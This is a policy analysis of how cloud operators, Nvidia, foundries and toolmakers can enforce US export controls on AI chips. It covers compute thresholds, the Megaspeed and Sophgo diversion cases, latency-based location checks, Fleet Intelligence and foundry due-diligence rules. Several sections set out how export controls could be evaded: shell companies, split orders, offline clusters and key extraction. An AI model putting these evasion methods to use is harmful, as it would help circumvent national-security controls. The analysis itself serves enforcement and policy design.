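One problem is that TPP measures a cluster's speed, while training depends on speed multiplied by time. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a week is well over the threshold but can do only about 5 × 10^23 operations. A customer with 750 H100s is under it but can do almost five times as much in 90 days. The total-operations threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would rank these two customers correctly. But BIS's measure is easier to enforce, because a seller can calculate it from a list of chips before anything ships, while total operations become known only as the customer uses the machines.

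The threshold applies only to restricted companies, so a coalition of cloud companies that wanted to cap all training runs would have to ask every large customer, including its best ones, the same questions.

### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

The simplest way for a customer to hide who controls it is to use a shell company. The rule is worded broadly here, requiring customer checks to cover direct and indirect ownership or control, and BIS explains that it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight thinks BIS is stretching the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. If so, a Chinese company that owned no shares in the Singapore start-up but ran it through contracts would count as its parent.

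The text covers shells well enough, but an operator can only act on what it finds. If a Singaporean resident holds the shares on paper for someone in Shenzhen, the register shows a Singaporean owner. Payments from a Chinese bank or logins from Chinese addresses might reveal the arrangement, but a careful customer would avoid both. An operator that missed the arrangement would probably have a good defense, because the legal question is what it knew or had strong reason to suspect.

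The rule works best with resellers. It covers restricted companies that get their computing power indirectly, as well as a customer elsewhere that is, in BIS's words, "participating in the training" of models for such a company. Suppose an operator leases 2,000 chips to a reseller and sees only one account. When the operator next orders hardware, its supplier will ask who the customers are. If the reseller won't tell the operator, the operator can't tell the supplier, and the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships. The reseller's secrecy can therefore hold up the operator's order, which gives the operator a reason to insist on names.

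Know-your-customer checks get weaker with each extra layer of resale. A reseller that buys from another reseller may receive only a written assurance about the final user, and pass it on. Katten's suggested ban on resale for restricted companies would help, but a ban on all resale isn't realistic because legitimate companies, including Microsoft, resell constantly.

Splitting an order between operators is the hardest workaround to stop, because nobody has to lie. Suppose a Chinese company openly rents 750 H100s from each of five unrelated operators in five countries. Each operator identifies the company correctly, counts 11.9 million TPP, and may supply it without a license. The company then has 3,750 chips in total, five times the threshold. If it could use them as efficiently as a single cluster, it would reach 10^25 operations in 11 weeks, instead of the 13 months it would need with 750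 chips.

An older control blocks some versions of this. BIS now says that a license has been required since 2023 if a restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data center's compute, and the passage Holland & Knight quotes sets no minimum size. So the company in the example could not take over five small data centers without a license. It would have to be a minority customer in each, at sites with at least 1,500 H100s or the equivalent. Many neoclouds run sites of that size.

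Splitting a training run across countries also slows it down, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and they do so far more slowly between countries than inside a building. Developers have found ways to reduce this traffic, but a run split across five distant sites would still lose some speed. Training one model this way might also change the legal position, because the five data centers start to look like linked data centers. But the link would exist in the customer's software, and the individual operators might not know about it. Much of a developer's work doesn't need linked sites, including running separate experiments, generating training data, and serving users, so splitting that work loses nothing.

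A supplier might see the pattern even when an operator can't. Nvidia sells to nearly all of these operators, and under the rule it should be collecting information on each one's customers, so it could notice the same name five times. But the threshold applies to each data center or linked group, so the discovery wouldn't by itself make a license necessary.

Egan and Heim anticipated this problem in 2023. They said that a threshold would require providers to cooperate with one another and with the government, and they asked the government to explain how much customer information competing clouds may share without breaking antitrust law. The new rule doesn't seem to set up any way to share this information. It also doesn't seem to require operators to report customers they turn away, so a refused customer can try another operator with a more convincing explanation. A private coalition could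 fill part of this gap by sending every large order to a shared register that adds up each customer's total, but its members would first need confidence that antitrust authorities would allow it.

### What an operator can tell about the work itself

These checks all cover who the customer is and how much computing power it rents. Enforcing a limit on what kind of AI people may build requires knowing what the chips are doing, and an operator has much less information about that.

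An operator still knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and can usually observe how busy they are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic among them. A service that answers users' questions runs on small groups of chips, and its load rises and falls with the time of day. Heim and colleagues therefore think providers could learn to separate large training runs from inference. This is an engineering judgment about methods that providers could develop, with no measured error rate. The 80 percent accuracy behind the coverage estimates has no firmer support.

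Those methods may also become less reliable over time. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, so a growing part of training looks like inference. A customer that wanted to hide a training run could also slow it down, break it up, or mix it with other work.

Telling a narrow tool from a general agent is a harder problem, and better monitoring of the same kind would not solve it. A model that predicts protein structures and one that writes software and acts on its own can use the same type of neural network and train on the same chips for the same number of weeks. They differ in their training data and in what their developers reward them for, which a cloud provider does not see.

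The exception for recommender systems in section 744.24 still depends on this distinction. It covers only systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products and content. To rely on it, the seller must file a report that lists the customer, the amount of compute and the checks the seller carried out.

ByteDance, for example, recommends videos to enormous numbers of people and also develops general AI models. If it rented 5,000 chips abroad for recommendations, a single night of language-model training would take the cluster outside the exception. The operator would see that the chips were busy, as they had been the night before. Traffic between the chips might not look any different, since recommender systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models. The seller's report would still describe the diligence done when the contract began.

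The exception may be narrower than it looks. Katten notes that the preamble to the rule seems to contradict it by stating that operators already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license. If the preamble is right, BIS will at least get to review each of those cases, but it would still be relying on the customer's own description of the work. To confirm that description, someone would have to inspect the code and data, which customers expect a cloud provider to keep confidential.

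## Can chip designers keep track of where their chips go?

A cloud operator's customer checks cover only the people who rent its chips, so they won't catch a chip that never reaches the data center it was sold for or is later removed. The companies that supply the chips would have to detect this. Nvidia matters most because it supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Until late 2026, Nvidia relied mainly on screening buyers before a sale and inspecting some sites afterward.

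### How a chip gets away from its seller

Many of Nvidia's chips pass through other companies before they reach a user. Server makers such as Super Micro and Giga Computing, a subsidiary of Taiwan's Gigabyte, build servers around the chips and sell them to cloud companies, or to distributors who find their own customers. Nvidia has closer ties to some neoclouds. Those that qualify as official Nvidia Cloud Partners get its public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

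The *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the Nvidia chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, describes a global compliance team that evaluates potential sales, researches buyers and looks for red flags. But the team can only evaluate sales it knows about. Suppose a server maker sells 50 eight-chip servers to a distributor in Malaysia, the distributor sells them to a new company nearby, and that company sells them to a trader in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have checked the distributor, and perhaps the new company, but it has no contract with the trader and may never learn of it. American export law still applies to each resale, but it can be enforced only if someone notices the resale.

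In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor legally imports them into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China, and disappears. He said shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

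Smuggling profits are large. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $1 million on China's gray market, nearly double the US list price. A smuggler who bought 50 servers at list price and resold them there could make more than $20 million before other expenses.

### How much smuggling there is

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend heavily on method. The coverage figures above are based on Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be worth about $20 billion at $30,000 each.

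The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The fund is an advocacy group that wants mandatory tracking, and it gives no range for the chip count and no method. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times finding that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025. At that rate, the total would be roughly $4 billion a year, a little below the fund's figure for 2024.

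C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, documented far less. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* puts these purchases at 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

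C4ADS's total of $13.4 million is less than a thousandth of the value of Epoch AI's central estimate. The total is a minimum, because C4ADS counts only chips that the paperwork names explicitly, and some of the paperwork it examined looked unreliable, with missing weights or suspiciously round prices. Epoch AI's estimate is probably closer to the truth, but it depends on a guess about how much smuggling stays hidden.

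### Prosecutions

The biggest criminal case concerns Super Micro's servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a company co-founder, according to Fortune (2026). They accuse him of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for November. Prosecutors did not name Super Micro in the case, and the company has opened an internal investigation.

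If the allegation is true, Nvidia's screening had little chance of catching the diversion. Nvidia would have sold to a large, established server maker that it had good reason to approve, and people inside that company would have begun the diversion. At $30,000 per H100, $2.5 billion is equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

Taiwan brought its first criminal case over AI chip smuggling in May 2026. Investigators raided 12 locations and sought to detain three people they accused of using forged documents to send Nvidia servers to mainland China. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that, according to the US Commerce and Justice departments, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the current administration. These cases came from police and customs work. Chip designers can refuse to sell to suspects,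 but they have no power to search warehouses.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that lost its Malaysian data center contract in April 2026, is a harder case because Nvidia knew it well. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

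Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. More than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

Coverage of this case has mixed together two suspicions. One is that Megaspeed physically moved chips into China. The other is that it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, which American rules mostly allowed until November 2026.

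The public evidence of physical diversion is a reported shortfall in chips and one police search. According to Epoch AI's summary, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. In early 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). The newspaper's source, an unnamed Indonesian official, alleged that much of the hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. The police did not comment on the allegation.

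The evidence of renting is stronger. Reuters obtained 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, placed with Megaspeed. That is about $3.5 million per system, so these were probably full racks of 72 chips. A supplier would now need a license to ship even five such racks to a data center that rented them to Alibaba. But the documents do not identify who finally used the computing power or contain evidence that any hardware went to China.

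The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026, citing the risk of diversion. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and the authorities have announced no charges against the company.

### What Nvidia knew, and when

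Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that Commerce and Justice published an unusual account of the investigation in November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

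Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, one of its largest customers in the region, about a month after the government asked for records and 17 months before the government blacklisted Megaspeed. During those 17 months, a server maker that already had Nvidia chips in stock could probably have kept supplying Megaspeed without violating a blacklist. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including Giga Computing, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). It isn't clear whether the server makers knew that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed.

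In public, Jensen Huang kept defending Megaspeed. He told Bloomberg in November 2025, five months after the ban, that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. About a year later, Tom's Hardware reports, he called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said of its chips, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". That statement may be accurate, but a count of installed chips leaves out any that someone imported and never installed.

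At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he had learned of the government's interest in Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he heard about the ban, which Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had ordered. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors, and he replied that his statements had been truthful.

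In a carefully worded written statement, Huang said he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would send them there. Export law is stricter, since being aware of a high probability that this will happen counts as knowledge. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, some of them months ago, but does not regard the company as a target, according to an unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

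### A conflict of interest at the top

Jensen Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang. Senator Ruben Gallego pointed out at the hearing that it was going on when Nvidia banned her company. In such conflicts, large companies usually have the executive tell the board and let someone else make decisions about that customer. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, describes the relationship as undisclosed, so Nvidia could not have taken that precaution.

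Teter stopped the sales, and Jensen Huang says he learned about it only later, which suggests that the compliance staff could act without him. The conflict did more to undermine what Nvidia told outsiders. Jensen Huang publicly vouched for Megaspeed, and his listeners did not know he had a personal reason to think well of the company. House members who questioned both men behind closed doors said Teter had contradicted Huang. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Teter also testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China.

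Several news organizations have reported that American officials suspect Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he did not believe this during their interactions and never gave her confidential information. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Beijing calls the allegation a smear, and Reuters could not reach her for comment. Singaporean police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed, and are still investigating the company and six other people.

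Singapore's government says that Alice Huang was both Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its key controllers. If she played down her role to the police, the company was unlikely to give a more accurate answer on a supplier's customer questionnaire.

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after the White House intervened. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Its chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence will report to Huang. A new board committee will oversee national security and export controls. The committee could help, provided its members hear about problems from someone other than the chief executive. Months before Huang resigned, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had asked Nvidia's audit committee whether diversion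 worth billions of dollars was a material risk. According to the letter, it was unclear whether the indictments had led to any board scrutiny.

### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification could have provided evidence of where Megaspeed's chips were without relying on anyone's word. It uses a secret key inside the chip and the time a signal takes to travel.

Suppose Nvidia wants to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia. A trusted computer near Kuala Lumpur, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. The signature proves which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

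Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark server receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur over fiber in less than 25 milliseconds, however good its connection.

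A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but no software can make it look closer than it is. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might come from a chip in China or from one on a congested network in Malaysia. Indirect cable routes and router delays also slow replies, so even a chip that hasn't been smuggled needs a landmark fairly close by to pass.

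The method therefore needs many landmarks, but they are cheap. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. Megaspeed alone imported hardware worth several hundred times these costs.

A radius of 500 km is good enough for Malaysia but not for Vietnam, because Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). By the same arithmetic, that requires a round trip of at most 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark would have to be very close to the chip and the chip would have to answer almost instantly.

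Some attacks would still work. Someone who extracted a chip's key could load it into a computer in Malaysia, which would then answer for the chip in Shenzhen. Someone who took over a landmark could report false times. A radio link carries signals at nearly the speed of light, which would stretch the 500 km limit to about 750 km. An owner could also move a chip between checks if enough time passed between them.

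The easiest way to evade tracking is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A training cluster needs fast connections between its own machines but can run offline, so a smuggler has no reason to let its chips respond to location checks. Some legitimate data centers also keep their machines offline for security. A chip that stops responding may be in a warehouse, broken, in a secure facility or in China, and someone has to visit the site to find out which.

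Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is using the chip. Alibaba ordered computing power in overseas data centers from Megaspeed, and if the chips stayed there, they could have passed every location check while engineers in China used them.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking for most of 2025 and 2026, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Chinese authorities had raised questions about the security of its chips, and according to Transformer, Nvidia feared that tracking would make overseas customers trust it less. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that an industry group that included Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Nvidia had said that software for checking location was "technically feasible to develop", as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, and researchers had already demonstrated it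 on H100 chips.

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free tool for managing data centers. Installation was optional, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it for Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official cloud partners. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States.

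The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. According to TecnoAndroid (2026), the program can read data from the chips but cannot change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. For the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the system also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. The system works with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that confirmation. An owner who altered the program might therefore be able to send false data about H100s. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location during a BIS audit.

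The software could help even though it can't detect a chip that is switched off. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and only 6,000 show up in the software, Nvidia can ask about the other 4,000. It could have asked Megaspeed the same thing in 2024. Megaspeed might have replied that the rest were waiting for installation, which is common in a fast-growing company, but an inspector could have gone to look at them. Nvidia says it will continue its physical inspections alongside the software.

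Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how fast data moves between them. Heim and colleagues think these signals could help a cloud operator recognize a large training run. In principle, Nvidia could use them to look for forbidden training at neoclouds whose operators didn't check. It has announced no such plan, and its customers would probably object strongly. The system can't disable a chip, so Nvidia would have to respond to any violation by refusing future sales or informing the authorities.

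Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers few chips so far. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it monitors more than 100,000, while Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. The world's stock of Nvidia AI chips was roughly 13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even if all the monitored chips were B200s, they would make up less than 2 percent of that stock, and the share would be even smaller today. The new requirement will raise the figure, but it leaves out American neoclouds, companies that buy servers for their own use, and the distributors and resellers between Nvidia and its customers. A pass-through company like the one in the Super Micro case could avoid the requirement by not calling itself a neocloud.

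Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*, it has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties either. Honest operators still have a good reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, which has a Malaysian hub, told Martin that his firm would install the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also complained that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of checks.

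Nvidia's likeliest penalty is to withhold the next shipment, which would mean nothing to a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear.

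## Can foundries and toolmakers check whom they are building for?

A company that can't get Nvidia's chips can design its own and order them from a foundry. If US law prohibits that too, it can have someone else place the order. Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI processors, appears to have obtained chips from TSMC this way.

### The Sophgo order

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. American export controls apply to its factories in Taiwan because they use American equipment. Without a license, TSMC may not make chips for Huawei, or certain advanced chips for any customer in China.

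In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo ordered them as if they were for its own products. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. The die matched the design that Sophgo had ordered, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

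TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. According to its annual report, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have gone to a restricted company. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of the 7-nanometer generation or newer that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei. Sophgo had denied doing any business with Huawei.

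Lennart Heim, a co-author of the cloud proposals described earlier and then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in* gives a lower figure, enough for about a million Ascend 910C processors, which contain two dies each. That would have met Huawei's needs for about a year. Epoch AI notes that many of the dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, so some of the compute that counts as Chinese-made probably relies on dies made in Taiwan.

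The fine for breaking export rules can be up to twice the value of the transactions, which is the basis for reports that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A penalty that large would be rare. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei. In August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential". TSMC says it is cooperating, and the committee says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

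### What TSMC could have noticed

Sophgo was openly Chinese, so TSMC only had to recognize what kind of chip it was making to stop the order, even without discovering Huawei's involvement. Heim argued that TSMC should have refused to make this chip for any company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly for AI.

The size of the die was one clue. Epoch AI estimates that each die in the 910C is about 665 square millimeters, several times the size of a phone processor. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits up to about 90 million transistors on a square millimeter, so a die that large could hold around 60 billion. A foundry can do this calculation without asking the customer. A few other products, such as graphics chips and network switches, also need very large dies, but TSMC could have asked Sophgo which product it was selling and to whom.

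The chip's layout was another clue. AI processors keep their high-bandwidth memory right beside the logic die and need wide connections along the die's edges to reach it. An engineer who was free to study the layout would probably have recognized those connections. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) found that contracts can forbid foundries from analyzing a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

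BIS had already told foundries in October 2023 to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later admitted that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. The warning sign also depended on the foundry knowing what the finished product would contain, but a customer could order bare dies from TSMC and have another company add the memory.

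### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a newer one is a controlled AI chip designed for data centers, and that shipping it requires a license. The customer's word is no longer enough to show otherwise. BIS based the test on the process and the transistor count because the foundry always knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

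| Who designed the chip | How the foundry can ship without a license | What it owes BIS |
|---|---|---|
| An approved designer, which the US government has vetted | The designer's status is enough | No quarterly report |
| An authorized designer, based in Taiwan or a listed friendly country and without a Chinese parent | The designer's status is enough, if it supplies the information BIS wants | A quarterly report |
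| Anyone else | A trusted company packages the chip and confirms that its transistor count is low enough | No quarterly report |

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Companies with a Chinese parent can't join because BIS thinks they would face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

For everyone else, the finished chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Either the foundry must package the chip itself, outside China, or one of 24 approved packaging companies must do so and confirm the transistor count. The count covers every die in the package, so a customer can't get a 60-billion-transistor design under the limit by dividing it into four dies of 15 billion each.

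Under this rule, TSMC would have needed a license for Sophgo's order. Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer because it was headquartered in China, and by the calculation above, a single die could have had about twice the permitted number of transistors. TSMC would not have had to find out whether Sophgo was lying.

The quarterly reports name the authorized designer and list the products and quantities the foundry sold it. The foundry also fills in a vetting form on whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it is on a US blacklist, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying or has listed a freight company as the final destination. Any worrying answer the foundry can't explain counts as a warning sign, and the foundry must investigate further before going ahead.

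These checks would be weaker against a better disguise. Suppose Huawei had used a new company in Taiwan with a local owner on paper. If the foundry believed the ownership papers, the company would count as an authorized designer and the transistor limit would not apply. The foundry would have the same problem as a cloud operator whose customer is a shell company from Singapore, except that the foundry could see it was making a very large AI chip and would have to report how many it sold.

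The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, only designers that had applied for approval were to have it, and only for 180 days after applying. The agency's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told S&P Global (2026) that designers in allied countries could therefore carry on as before. Others took the delay as a sign that BIS had fallen behind, and the industry has been asking Congress to give the agency more staff. Until BIS works through the applications, foundries are doing much of the vetting.

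### A missing license requirement, and the November 2026 amendment

Presuming that a chip is controlled has little effect unless controlled chips need a license. The worldwide license requirement came from a different measure, President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. Senator Warren argued in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that this had accidentally removed the requirement the foundry rule depended on. A front company in Malaysia or Singapore might once again be able to order chips from TSMC. A month before Warren's letter, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*, two other senators had asked BIS to deal with Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries that order custom chips.

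Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, thought the law was ambiguous. In his August letter he wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. If so, they kept checking customers for more than a year while it was unclear whether they had to. But Moolenaar gave no evidence for this, and TSMC had good reason to be careful because it was under investigation at the time.

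The November 2026 rule on remote access seems to have settled the question. Holland & Knight describes a worldwide license requirement for foundries and packagers when the designer of an advanced AI chip is neither approved nor authorized. The rule also leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The change applies to designers in countries that need a license for AI chips, and Morrison Foerster says the location of a designer's ultimate parent can matter too. Approved and authorized designers can still overcome the presumption as before. Other designers could rely only on the packaging and transistor tests, so the rule presumably cuts back those options.

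Suppose a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners designs a networking chip with 20 billion transistors. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and ship it without a license. Singapore is now on the list of countries that need one, so the company may have to apply for approval or wait for a license, even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. BIS wants this oversight because companies in such countries could use factories elsewhere to make advanced chips. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which has a large chip industry but is outside the group of countries whose designers can be authorized.

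### What a toolmaker knows

ASML is one step further from the user than the foundry. It knows which factory has each machine, and its maintenance engineers can tell how heavily each one runs. But the circuit pattern comes from a mask, a plate that the foundry loads into the machine. The same machine can print phone processors in the morning and AI chips in the afternoon, and ASML does not need to know whose chips they are.

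Deciding whether a given factory may have a given machine is therefore simpler than the check a foundry must make, but a toolmaker can still get it wrong. The American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over equipment for SMIC, China's largest foundry, which the US government had blacklisted in December 2020. According to VOA Dari's *انتقال غیرقانونی وسایل تولید چپ به چین*, the company sent ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary sent them on to China without a license, in at least 56 shipments worth $126 million during 2021 and 2022. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. The Commerce Department's complaint was about Applied Materials' own shipments, whereas in the Sophgo case the customer deceived the supplier.

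### New machines, spare parts and servicing

Refusing to sell a factory new machines only limits its growth, but withholding spare parts and servicing would reduce the output of its existing machines. Lithography machines need regular maintenance because their lasers contain parts that wear out and their optics must stay aligned to within a few nanometers. A factory's staff can do the routine work, but they depend on the manufacturer for many parts and for difficult repairs.

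TSMC's factory in Nanjing gives some indication of how much foundries value a steady supply. Until the end of 2025, a standing exemption let it import American equipment without separate licenses. The Commerce Department then gave it a license that it must renew every year. In a statement quoted by SoylentNews, TSMC said the license "ensures uninterrupted fab operations and product deliveries". That suggests production would eventually have suffered without it, but TSMC did not say how soon.

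Two Chinese memory makers provide better evidence of how quickly a cutoff takes effect. In October 2018 the US government blacklisted Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that had barely started production, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers. The press later reported that the company was preparing to halt production in March 2019, about five months after the cutoff. In October 2022, after new American restrictions, toolmakers reportedly paused support for machines already installed at Yangtze Memory, an established producer, but the company kept making chips.

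Neither case isolates the effect of losing servicing. Fujian Jinhua also lost materials and the Taiwanese partner that was supplying its technology, and some of Yangtze Memory's suppliers may have returned later. An established factory has trained staff and a stock of parts, and it can strip some machines to keep others running. A reasonable guess is that a new factory would be in serious trouble within months of losing support, while an experienced one would lose output gradually and might keep some lines running for a year or more. The damage would probably come faster at the most advanced factories, because many parts of an EUV machine are available only from ASML.

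A toolmaker that cuts off a factory also cuts off all of the factory's customers. AI chips take up only a small part of leading-edge production, so if ASML stopped servicing TSMC over one forbidden AI chip, most of the lost production would be phone, computer and networking chips.

### Who gets chips, and what they do with them

Upstream companies can enforce a rule about who gets chips much more easily than a rule about what the chips are used for. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into downstream use, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

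Studying designs more closely would help a foundry identify AI chips, but not distinguish between their uses. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions, one specialized for a stage of inference and the other with more and faster memory. Epoch AI notes that both contain the same compute die. A foundry that made the die would not know which version it was for or what anyone would run on it.

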